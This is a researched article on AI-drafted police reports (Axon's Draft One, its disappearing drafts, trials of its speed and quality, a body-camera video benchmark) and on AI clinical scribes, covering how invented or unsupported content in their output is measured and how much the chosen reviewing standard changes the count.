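The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes such tools, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 using public records, user manuals and Axon's marketing. The software transcribes the camera's audio, and a variant of ChatGPT turns the dialogue into a narrative written from the officer's perspective. Draft One doesn't process the video. The draft has bracketed placeholders where officers can add what they observed. Officers are supposed to correct the text and sign an acknowledgement that Draft One generated it. They can then paste it into the department's records system.

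A placeholder is a kind of gap statement, but only the officer sees it. The officer can fill it in or delete it, and either way the finished report doesn't show where the gap was. A sentence the officer added from memory looks the same as one the software drew from the soundtrack.

Some of this mixing is legitimate. A police report is the officer's own account, so it can include things the camera missed. "The man ran to the car" is an unsupported claim in a summary of the three-minute recording, but an officer who saw him run can include it in the report. A model shouldn't add the same sentence as a guess, and a prosecutor reading the report can't tell whether the officer saw the man run or the model guessed it.

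In the acknowledgement, officers confirm that the report matches their recollection, not that it matches the recording. In a 2024 Associated Press story carried by The Independent, an Oklahoma City sergeant describes a report that Draft One wrote in eight seconds, instead of the 30 to 45 minutes he would normally have spent. He called it "100% accurate". It included another officer's mention of the colour of the car the suspects had run from, which he didn't remember hearing. The software was probably right, and recovering such details is one of the best arguments for it. But the sergeant could have confirmed this one only by playing the recording.

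The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also opposes these tools, but it worries about the reverse, that reading a draft will change what the officer remembers. It considers this problem unsolvable even in theory. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) presents the ACLU's full case, which also covers bias, unreliability and transparency.

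To get officers to read the draft, some systems insert odd details that the officer has to find and remove, according to the trade publication Police1. Such checks can fail. EFF found that Axon had told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that let officers bypass Draft One's safeguards against unread drafts at least three times.

### What a transcript leaves out

Of the eight claims in the three-minute example, a transcript would clearly support only one, that the officer asked whether the man lived there. It would also contain the man's request for a lawyer, which the original summary omitted. It would not contain the porch, the grey jacket, the nod or the blue car. The door slam would be missing too, because a transcript records only speech and nobody mentioned the door.

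A system that works from a transcript has no information about a visible event unless someone mentions it. Suppose an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man. The transcript shows that the officer gave the order, but not whether the man was resisting, lying still or having a seizure. EFF asks how a reader should interpret the sentence "the subject made a threatening gesture" in a finished report, since the officer may have added it or the model may have inferred it from the audio alone. It also asks whether the software would treat a "yeah" that means "I'm listening" as agreement, or even as a confession.

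Officers can partly compensate by describing aloud what they see. The draft then repeats their description, which may be useful but is no more independent of the officers than a report typed from memory.

The ACLU cites customer complaints that Axon's Draft One does worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents, loud surroundings and unrelated talk such as radio chatter. These complaints are not measurements, but they fit the tests by Senthil and Fokoué, in which Whisper's word error rate on police video was about twice as high for complex crashes as for routine traffic stops.

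### Recorded words and real events

In January 2026 the television station FOX 13 reported that an AI-written draft described a police officer in Heber City, Utah, turning into a frog. Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background during a call. In an interview quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, Sergeant Rick Keel said the software "picked up on the movie". According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), the draft came from Draft One, which the department was trying alongside a rival, Code Four. The department kept using AI and added more review.

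The microphone recorded dialogue from the film, and the transcript may have been accurate, unlike the speech that Whisper invents from noise. The model's error was to treat the film's characters as part of the encounter and the events they described as having happened. This is the same error as that of the models that reported seeing objects a cooking presenter had only mentioned.

The table gives the Heber City case and EFF's "yeah" alongside two invented examples.

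| Words on the recording | What the recording supports | What a draft might claim |
|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue about turning into a frog | A film was playing nearby | The officer turned into a frog |
| "Stop resisting," from the officer | The officer gave this order | The man resisted |
| "He hit her," from a neighbour | The neighbour made this accusation | The man hit her |
| "Yeah," while the officer is talking | The man said "yeah" | The man agreed |

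A draft can avoid most of these errors by attributing the words to a speaker. The recording supports "A neighbour said that he hit her" even if the neighbour was lying. But the software must then identify who was speaking, and the tests described below suggest that this is harder than transcribing the words correctly.

Nobody would approve a report about a frog, but SmarterArticles argues that the dangerous errors are small and plausible, such as writing that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he reached "toward" it. Fradella and White relate a serious example from an October 2026 ABC News report. An officer in Australia tested Draft One on footage from an old case, and the draft included a claim that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer found that the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

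That is an intrinsic error as the opening section defines it, because the recording contradicts the claim. It also shows that better coverage would not prevent every error, since the woman's answer was already on the soundtrack. The recogniser may have missed the "no", or the language model may have left it out while writing.

### Systems that also use the video

In the latest descriptions, Draft One still worked from audio alone. The Missouri Sheriffs' Association's *AI Police Report Writing Ahead* (2025) says Axon had experimented with computer vision but it needed more work, and Fradella and White (December 2026) describe a system that transcribes audio and then writes a report. Some other products analyse video, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Others don't use the recording and have officers type in the facts or answer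 questions aloud.

Adding video should help with the porch and the blue car, but it also brings in the invented visual details covered earlier. Mustafa and Husain (2026) knew of no published evaluation of video models on police footage, so they built a small one, UKBWV-27, in *From Weapons to Events*. It has 27 body-worn camera recordings from 16 British police forces, totaling 118 minutes. The recordings range from 26 seconds to almost 16 minutes, with a median of about two and a half minutes.

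News outlets had published 24 of the recordings, and police forces had published the other three. The researchers removed studio segments, CCTV and anything with a broadcaster's captions, so that the models received only body-camera footage. The set includes many cases of Taser use, armed confrontations and violent arrests, but few of the routine encounters that fill most police shifts.

Every system went through the same steps. A separate model first divided each recording into chapters. Within each chapter, the system being tested listed events with start and end times, described who did what to whom, identifying people by role, and transcribed the speech, labeling each line as spoken by an officer, a member of the public or someone else. GPT-5 then sorted the events into 16 types, such as handcuffing or a foot chase. It worked from the text alone and could not add or delete events or change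 their times.

The researchers compared three general models with their own hybrid, which uses one component for the pictures and another for the sound, then has GPT-5 combine the results. They also ran the hybrid without its sound component.

| System | Unsupported events | Speech with wrong or missing speaker | Word error rate | Event F1 | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% | 63.1% | 0.44 |
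| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% | 60.6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% | 52.0% | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% | 49.7% | 0.38 |
| Hybrid without sound component | 13.9% | n/a | n/a | 56.5% | 0.39 |

The first column is the unsupported-claim rate, counted over events instead of claims. At the hybrid's rate, a list of 20 events would contain between two and three that the recording doesn't support. The sound component made the hybrid better at finding events but barely changed the unsupported rate.

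Event F1 measures how well a system's events match the human list. Two events match if they have the same type and a temporal overlap (IoU) of at least 0.3. The last column averages the overlap over matched events only, so its minimum is 0.3, and Gemini's 0.35 is close to that. An overlap of 0.44 corresponds to placing a ten-second event about four seconds too early or too late. A reviewer who clicked on such an anchor would usually reach part of the event but could miss how it began.

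The word error rates are far lower than those that Senthil and Fokoué measured with a small version of Whisper. Newer models explain part of the difference. But the reference transcripts were corrected Whisper output, which may favour systems whose output resembles Whisper's, and the scoring left out unintelligible speech. The best system got most of the words right but failed to give the correct speaker for more than a quarter of the utterances, including some that it missed altogether. Misattribution is serious when a bystander's threat appears under the suspect's name, or an officer's words under a witness's.

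Mustafa and Husain also broke down the event F1 by the type of recording:

| Recordings | Number | Hybrid | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 8 | 68.3% | 64.8% | 57.2% | 53.6% |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 12 | 58.9% | 50.4% | 42.1% | 40.8% |
| Over 5 minutes | 7 | 53.0% | 52.1% | 40.3% | 38.4% |
| Mostly shouting or crowd noise | 3 | 49.7% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 37.8% |

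All four systems did worse on recordings of more than five minutes than on short ones, and worst on noisy ones. They also scored about 9 to 12 points lower on recordings released with captions than on those released as plain footage, even though the researchers had cut the captioned segments. These scores reflect missed and mismatched events. The researchers did not report unsupported events by type of recording, so the results don't show that models invent more when people are shouting, though the earlier research on noise gives some reason to expect it.

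### How far to trust the 13.6%

A judge model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, received the video, the sound and one event at a time, and decided whether the event was supported. To validate the judge, two people labelled 100 events, 25 from each system, without knowing which system had produced each event or what the judge had decided. Their final labels were 75 supported and 25 unsupported. The judge matched 96 of these labels, rejecting three supported events and accepting one unsupported event.

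That is much better than the checkers did in *VidOmni-Bench*, but the task was easier because the judge was given a single event and its time interval rather than a long description. The sample also included only 25 unsupported events, so the share of such events that the judge wrongly accepts could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to almost 20%.

The judge's mistakes also affect the headline rates. It flagged 4% of supported events and 96% of unsupported ones. If that holds for every event in the benchmark, a measured rate *r* corresponds to a true rate of

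(*r* − 0.04) / (0.96 − 0.04).

The hybrid's 13.6% then becomes about 10%, and Nemotron's 29.5% becomes about 28%. The correction is rough, but it suggests that false alarms matter more for the better systems. The rate also includes more than pure inventions, because events that were only partly supported, too uncertain to call or duplicates counted as unsupported. Of the 25 events counted as unsupported in the validation sample, people had labelled 15 as plainly unsupported, five as partly supported and five as uncertain.

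Two AI models proposed the events on the human list and two people corrected them, so the list may omit events that both models missed. Any such omission affects the F1 scores but not the unsupported-event rate, which the judge determined from the footage.

Mustafa and Husain call the set a pilot and draw no general conclusions about reliability. They ran each system once, gave no confidence intervals for the main results, and used the same recordings when designing their prompts. The models may also have learned about some of these incidents from public news coverage. Under these conditions, the gap between the hybrid and Gemini, 13.6% against 14.2%, is too small to be meaningful. The gap between either of them and Nemotron probably is meaningful, and Nemotron is the only one of the three general models that a force could run on its own computers. None of these systems is Draft One, and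 listing events is a different task from writing a report, so the rates are weak evidence about the drafts that officers sign today.

The study shows why police would want such a system. In a year-long trial in London, 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totalling 12,212 hours, and officers said prosecutors and other investigators often could not view the footage. Every system in the benchmark processed a minute of video in under 39 seconds. Mustafa and Husain propose using the output to find relevant moments and checking anything that enters a record against the footage. They did not measure how long that checking would take.

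### Whether drafting saves time

Speed is the main selling point of Draft One. Axon claims it halves report-writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), and the company's chief executive has talked of freeing up 25% of an officer's time. That would be a large gain for a department with vacancies, such as East Palo Alto's in California, which had a budget for 36 officers and was eight short when KQED reported on its contract. The contract costs about $40,000 a year. The city's police chief, Jeff Liu, called faster reports a win if they came "without compromising accuracy".

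The best test of the claim is a randomised trial by Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and colleagues. It covered 85 officers and 755 reports at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. Only some officers had access to Draft One. The researchers used time stamps to measure how long each report took from start to filing, and found that access made no difference. According to a Forbes article that Techdirt quotes, officers saved time on typing but spent it removing irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding important facts the software had missed.

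Most of the officers nevertheless believed that Draft One had made them faster. This makes testimonials hard to rely on, including Sergeant Keel's estimate that AI saves him six to eight hours a week in Heber City. His estimate could still be right, because departments differ and the trial tested an early version. Time stamps can also include interruptions unrelated to writing, but a saving of half the writing time should have shown up despite them.

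Manchester, the first department to test Draft One, stopped using it in 2024. So did Anchorage, Alaska, after three months. Its deputy chief had hoped the tool would save significant time but "did not find that to be the case", because reviewing the drafts took up the time saved, according to an Alaska Public Media interview reported by EFF. Officers also had to add what they had seen, because the drafts left it out. In a summary published by the ACLU, Adams cites a study that found a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

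Reviewing the drafts cancels out the time saved, but that review is also supposed to keep invented content out of the record. A department could get the time back by having officers check less, and the average filing time would make that look like success. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of a report's narrative themselves, according to Fradella and White. That figure could result from an excellent draft or from an officer who had stopped reading closely.

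### Whether the reports are better

Supporters also expect better reports. The law professor Ferguson writes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that the technology promises to make them more accurate and comprehensive. This is plausible because officers write some reports hours after an event, and a transcript preserves people's words better than memory does. A fair comparison is with the reports officers write unaided, which also contain mistakes.

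Adams took part in one such comparison, which the ACLU describes. The researchers gave 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 senior officers who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. The officers did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. They rated each report for clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness. Reports drafted with AI used longer words, were harder to read and showed no reliable advantage in overall quality. They were also rated less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

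The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds. Its p-value was 0.038, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real difference. With five ratings, the probability of at least one such gap arising by chance is about 18%, if the ratings are independent. The study also measured how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, not whether they matched the recordings. Readers would not lower their rating for an invented detail that fit the story, but they might for a true detail that seemed odd.

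There is no independent evidence that AI makes police reports more accurate, and only modest evidence that it makes them less accurate. Adams was involved in both the Manchester trial and the comparison of reports, so more studies by other groups would help. None of this research measures how often Draft One produces unsupported claims, and the product's design makes that rate hard to calculate.

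### Drafts that disappear

To measure how often Draft One invents something, researchers would need to compare its original draft with the recording. Comparing the draft with the signed report as well would show how many errors the officer removed. But EFF found that the software doesn't keep the original draft. Once the officer has pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, the draft is gone, along with any record of which sentences came from the model. If an officer generated several drafts from one recording, nobody can check whether they differed.

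Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said at a round-table discussion that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company wanted to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches". Another Axon official compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to keep every version of a report while typing it.

The comparison works for an officer's own revisions but not for the first draft, which the officer didn't write. EFF argues that there are two authors, and that both the draft from Axon's software and the officer's edited version should be kept. Suppose a signed report says that a man made a threatening gesture, and the footage shows none. If the sentence was in the draft, the officer failed to catch an error. If the officer added it, the explanation may be a faulty memory or a lie. A court would treat these cases very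 differently, but the final report alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Police departments that use the software say that the officer is the author of the report. Westword quotes a spokesperson in Boulder, Colorado, as saying that every report is "100 percent the responsibility" of the officer who authors it. In nearby Aurora, officers can't submit a draft directly and typically paste it into a Word document to revise it first. These policies make clear who is accountable for the report, but they don't help anyone find out how often the software is wrong.

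Axon points to its audit logs, but the examples EFF obtained record when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, and nothing about the text. Counting the reports written with Draft One can also be difficult. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, was able to find more than 3,000 from about four months because it requires a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". The police in Lafayette, Indiana, a department that Axon has promoted as a customer, told EFF they had no way to produce such a list. Axon tracks which reports use the software, and exported the data for Frederick when a journalist asked for it.

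### Disclosure, retention and refusal

Utah and California have passed laws on AI-drafted police reports, and Ferguson has urged other states to follow them. EFF described Utah's law as requiring disclosure for any AI-generated report. California's law, SB 524, was still a bill when EFF reviewed it in July 2025. The bill required disclosure whenever AI wrote all or part of an official report, and it required departments to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. EFF concluded that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with the bill.

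With a disclosure, defence lawyers know to ask about the software, and the reports can be found by searching, as in Palm Beach County. A stored draft also lets anyone compare it with the final version to see which sentences came from the model. If the recording survives too, researchers could measure how many unsupported claims the software writes and how many the officers remove. But because the requirement refers to the "first" draft, an officer who dislikes one draft and generates another may end up editing a text that the department doesn't have to keep.

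Some prosecutors and police have set their own limits. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative produced with AI assistance, though it said in a memo that it hopes such reports will become reliable in the near future. Oklahoma City's police showed Draft One to local prosecutors, who advised caution, and decided not to use it for arrests, felonies or violent crimes. By contrast, police in Lafayette and Fort Collins, Colorado, use such tools for investigations at every level, according to the Missouri Sheriffs' Association.

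Oklahoma City's rule confines mistakes to cases where they are likely to do less damage, but the department will learn little about how the software handles a chaotic arrest, with several people shouting and events happening out of view. The British benchmark suggests that current systems perform worst on such recordings, which are also the ones where an accurate report matters most.

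## Clinical notes from recorded consultations

Doctors use software that works much like Draft One. An *ambient scribe* records and transcribes a consultation, then uses a language model to write the clinical note, which the clinician checks and signs. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the charity CARE, reports that 98% of British general practitioners can use AI transcription through a single supplier. Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) counts 27 scribes in use, none regulated as a medical device. It also reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes had mistranscribed drugs and diagnoses.

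As with a police report, the author can add things the microphone missed. But a clinical note also has fixed headings, and some are for information that an audio recording rarely contains.

### Headings that the audio cannot fill

Many notes use the SOAP format. The Subjective section contains what the patient reports, and the Objective section contains what the clinician observes or measures. The Assessment gives the clinician's interpretation, and the Plan sets out what happens next.

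The Objective section is the hardest to write from audio, because clinicians look, touch and measure without always describing the result aloud. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcripts of 45 rehabilitation sessions with the notes that the therapists wrote. Five AI judges voted on whether the transcript supported each of the 862 claims in those notes, and 475 claims (55%) were judged unsupported. These included observations of how a patient walked and measurements of how far, which nobody had said aloud.

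A scribe should leave such things for the clinician to add. But in the notes a language model learned from, findings usually follow the words "Physical examination", so the model tends to add some. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, drafts by three open models matched between 8% and 17% of the therapists' claims that the transcript did not support. Some of these matches are probably mistakes by the judges, since the share fell to between 3% and 8% for claims that all five judges had agreed were unsupported. The others resemble the nod in the three-minute example, which the model guessed correctly.

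Developers can tell the model how to handle information missing from the transcript. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, published the prompts they tried for a commercial scribe. Several told the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where the transcript had nothing for a field, and one told it to omit empty sections. But some of these prompts also included the line "Always document if drug allergies are present or not". If nobody asked about allergies, that line pushes the model towards an answer that the consultation does not contain.

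### Three scribes, 142 consultations

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count of scribes' errors. The researchers, who also tested whether AI judges notice omissions, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. Real clinicians had recorded 57 of the consultations with actors as patients, in the style of British general practice. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40.

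Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A received the written transcript and produced two notes per consultation, one for each of two templates. This gave 565 notes in all, most of them from August 2026. None of the products had access to a patient record.

The checking had two stages. First, Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times. In each of the first eleven passes, it looked for one known kind of failure, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue.

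Then two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, were given the full note and transcript and tried to refute each of the 5,898 possible errors. An error counted as verified if both models failed to refute it. When they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. This left 618 verified errors, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

Several passes could report the same mistake, so the 618 findings represent perhaps 265 distinct errors. Repeated findings don't affect the share of notes with at least one finding, but that share depends on which consultations were chosen. It was 43.4% for the recorded British consultations, 28.3% for the American ones, and lower still for those the researchers wrote.

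The rate also varied by product, at 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the products because Scribe A worked from a clean transcript, which ruled out speech-recognition errors, and supplied half of the notes.

Two clinicians checked samples of the verified findings without knowing which items the models had upheld. One, a study author, agreed with 20 of 21, and the other, who was not involved in the study, agreed with all 12. Few of the 618 findings are therefore likely to be false alarms, but the models may have missed or wrongly rejected many real errors.

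The study did not compare scribes' notes with notes that clinicians wrote themselves, so it can't show whether scribes make the record worse. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's evaluation that found invented content in 31% of its scribe's notes and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. They have a commercial interest in the subject because their company, Composo, builds tools for evaluating AI, but they published their prompts, verdicts and code, so others can repeat the count.

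### An examination over the telephone

In one of the telephone consultations, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot. Scribe C's note of that call has a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash.

Fox and colleagues classify the error as history written up as examination, meaning that the note put the caller's description of the rash under a heading for the clinician's findings. The recording supports the claim that the patient reported a rash, but under "Physical examination" the same words mean that a clinician looked at the rash and saw these features.

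This makes the error hard to catch by checking claims one at a time. A system that splits the note into claims, drops the headings and searches the transcript for "rash" will find good support. The heading has to stay attached to the claim so the checker looks for evidence of an examination as well as a rash.

The note contradicts the recording (an intrinsic error), since the clinician's words show that no examination took place. A doctor who later reads the note will probably give the description more weight than a caller's account deserves, and may decide not to examine the patient.

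Scribes B and C made this kind of error in ten consultations between them. The 42 findings come to about 13 distinct errors, and all 42 received the most serious grade, for errors that could plausibly change a patient's care. In a related case, Scribe C listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the measured vital signs and changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C. An error rate can't be calculated from the ten consultations, because the researchers had no reliable label for which of the others were remote.

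A note that acknowledged the missing examination might read: "Physical examination: none, telephone consultation. The patient describes a rash." This keeps everything the patient said, and the next doctor can see that no clinician has seen the rash yet.

### Sorting the unsupported claims from the rest

The 31.3% covers every sort of failure, including facts that a note left out. The table gives some of the verified cases.

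| In the consultation | In the note | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's name is inaudible | The patient is called "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug | Extrinsic content |
| The answer to a question about allergies is inaudible | The patient is allergic to aspirin | Extrinsic content |
| The clinician still has to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) | The clinic performed an ECG that day | Intrinsic error |
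| The clinician offers a choice of two antibiotics | The clinician prescribed both | Intrinsic error |
| The clinician suggests a thumb splint, then corrects this to an arm brace | "Thumb spica applied" | Intrinsic error |
| The clinician tells the patient it looks like gastroenteritis | Advice for gastroenteritis, but no diagnosis | Omission |

The patient with the invented aspirin allergy had come in with chest pain. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so a colleague who trusted the note might have withheld it.

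Fox and colleagues classed 181 of the findings as additions and 207 as wrong output. These 388 findings, 63% of the total, correspond roughly to unsupported claims. Another 143 were omissions, 46 were irrelevant or misplaced text, and 41 fitted no class. The researchers report that 15.4% of all notes had a verified omission, so about half of the flagged notes had only other kinds of failure. They do not give the share of notes with at least one unsupported claim.

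Scribes may invent identity details and calendar dates less often in ordinary use. When a patient's name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, the scribes often made it up, and a man who introduced himself as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". A scribe connected to the patient's record would normally have this information. When a patient said that a pain had started "yesterday", Scribe C wrote that it began on August 9, 2026, the day before it processed the audio. A scribe in a clinic has the date of the visit and can work out when the pain began from that.

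Excluding the invented identities lowers the share of notes with a verified failure from 31.3% to 27.3%, and excluding the dates as well lowers it to 24.8%, so most of the flagged notes had something else wrong with them. The 24.8% is not an estimate for scribes with access to records, because access might not prevent every identity or date error and might prevent other errors, such as a wrong list of medicines.

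The identity errors also matter because they show what these products do when the audio doesn't contain the information for a field. A patient record can supply the missing name, but not the inaudible answer about aspirin.

### The instruction that sets the count

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the 31.3% figure depended on their method. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. They changed only the instruction and kept the same model, evidence and settings.

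Under the strict instruction in the main study, the model was to refute a possible error "if at all defensible" or when in doubt. Acceptable defences included paraphrase, normal documentation practice, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. Under the lenient instruction, the model was to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the passage corrected before it entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

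| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

"Lenient" here means that alleged errors are accepted more readily, which is harsher on the scribe. The new wording raised the share of verified errors by almost 70 percentage points. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker, the more elaborate part of the design, raised it by one point. The choice of model also mattered a good deal, since GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude under the same strict instruction.

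The increase is partly due to the lenient standard counting text that a reviewer would want changed, even if it isn't false. Text under the wrong heading is seldom false but should be moved, so the share verified as errors rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. The share rose in every category with enough cases to compare, from at most 31% of possible errors under the strict standard to at least 63% under the lenient one.

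No outside standard settles which count is right, but there is some evidence that the strict one is too low. The researchers included 13 refuted items, all rated important by the models, in the samples that the two clinicians checked, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine failures. In one, the consulting clinician had given a general warning about meningitis, but the note said that the patient had a rash that does not fade under pressure, a danger sign. Elsewhere, the record described a rash that does fade. Still, the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with anything presented to them as an error.

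The same effect makes published error rates hard to compare. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three earlier audits, compared with 23% in this study. The strict reviewers confirmed only 6.1% of possible omissions and 24.6% of possible fabrications, partly because they accepted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. A doctor who looks for an allergy in the allergy section would count it as missing if it was recorded elsewhere.

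According to Fox and colleagues, NHS guidance in England requires an organisation that adopts an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but there is no standard for measuring that rate. A supplier could therefore justifiably report either 28% or 97% as the share of these 115 notes that contained an error.

### How much a note may infer

Justified clinical inference, one item on the strict list of defences, is itself disputed. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) that researchers greatly overcount invented content in clinical notes by treating medical reasoning as fabrication.

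In one study, a language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 transcripts, and two AI judges checked the notes' claims. The literal judge flagged any claim nobody had directly stated. The inference-aware judge also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and any conclusion a trained clinician could reasonably draw. It could look up medical terms in a reference collection, and it flagged a claim only as a last resort. On average, the literal judge flagged 35.2% of a note's claims, human annotators 10.4% and the inference-aware judge 9.1%.

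(The 9.1% has nothing to do with the 9.3% in the counting experiment. One is a share of all the claims in a note, and the other is a share of passages that a model had already picked out as possible errors.)

The sample case is a man with burning stomach pain who takes ibuprofen every day.

| Claim | What the transcript contains | Literal judge | Inference-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes lisinopril | He takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Flagged | Accepted |
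| He has "postprandial" pain | It hurts after he eats | Flagged | Accepted |
| He has peptic ulcer disease | Typical symptoms and a test for ulcer-causing bacteria, but no named diagnosis | Flagged | Accepted |
| He is "alert, in no acute distress" | Nothing about his general appearance | Flagged | Accepted |
| Consider a specialist referral if symptoms persist | Nothing about a referral | Flagged | Accepted |
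| He is allergic to sulfonamides | He is allergic to penicillin | Flagged | Flagged |

Vachhani and colleagues are right that the literal standard is useless for clinical notes. Patients don't speak in medical terms, so much of the work of writing a note is translating what they say. If developers trained models to satisfy the literal judge, the models would write transcripts with headings. Also, when a note gives a plan without a diagnosis, the next doctor has to guess why the patient is taking the drug.

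But inference explains only part of the fall from 35% to 9%. Some of the fall comes from claims such as the lisinopril one, which involve no inference and which hardly anyone would call invented. The researchers do not report how much came from synonyms and how much from diagnoses and plans. They also compare the judge and the annotators only by average rates, without reporting claim-by-claim agreement. Two reviewers who each flag about 10% of claims may be flagging different ones.

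More fundamentally, a judge that accepts whatever a clinician might reasonably conclude will also accept most plausible inventions, including many false ones. In the sample note, for example, the judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The note also gives the man's age as 54, but his age isn't in the transcript, which the researchers had anonymised.

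The same note gives him a "15 pack-year" smoking history. Pack-years are the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years. He said only that he had smoked for about 15 years, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. At half a pack a day, it would be 7.5.

A useful test is whether the recorded words establish a claim or only make it likely. Replacing a term with an exact equivalent passes. Changing "Zestril" to "lisinopril" is safe because the two names always refer to the same drug, but one of the scribes in the census changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an allergy tablet. Arithmetic also passes if every number in it is known, so "yesterday" can be converted to a date, but the pack-years can't be calculated.

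Diagnoses need separate treatment because they are opinions, so it matters who made them. If the clinician named a diagnosis, the note should include it. Scribe A's repeated failure to do this was among the largest groups of errors in the census. If the clinician did not name the diagnosis, the software made it. It may be a good diagnosis, and the scribe could show it to the clinician as a suggestion, but it should not enter the record as the clinician's view unless the clinician adopts it. According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's regulator makes the same distinction, treating a scribe as a medical device if it produces a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state.

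An AI summary should not add observations or actions that were not recorded, however routine they are. "Alert, in no acute distress" means that somebody looked at the patient and formed that impression. A line about a referral states what the clinician intends to do. Only the clinician knows whether such statements are true, so only the clinician can add them to the note.

### Rates per sentence and rates per note

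The lowest well-known error rate for AI clinical notes, 1.47% of sentences, comes from Asgari and colleagues, whose prompts appear earlier in this section. They used a version of GPT-4 that is now long out of date and ran 18 experiments on the same 25 consultations, from the collection of British recordings that the census also used. Two doctors reviewed every sentence of the resulting 450 notes, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found invented content in 191 of the 12,999 sentences, and judged that 84 of these could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

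That seems far better than one note in three, but the units differ. The notes averaged 29 sentences. If every sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing an invention, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%.

The real share was probably somewhat lower, because inventions clustered. One experiment, in which the model listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, accounted for 54 of the 191 inventions. A rate of 1.47% per sentence could still mean an invention in roughly a third of the notes. That this is close to the census figure of 31.3% is a coincidence, because the census included omissions, tested newer products and used a different standard of review.

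The study's omission rate has yet another denominator. The doctors found 1,712 transcript sentences whose content should have been in the notes but was not. That is 3.45% of all 49,590 transcript sentences, including greetings and small talk. Comparing this with the 1.47% rate for inventions makes omissions look a little over twice as common, but the doctors found nine times as many omissions as inventions. A smaller share of the omissions were serious (17%, against 44% of inventions).

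| | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Judged serious | 84 | 286 |

The overall rates also average over good and bad designs. One revised prompt led to one serious invention in 25 notes, while the experiment that listed facts first led to 25 such inventions. The researchers chose the experiments to improve their own product, so the 1.47% rate describes their development process rather than any scribe a clinic could buy. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, says that published rates of invented content in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

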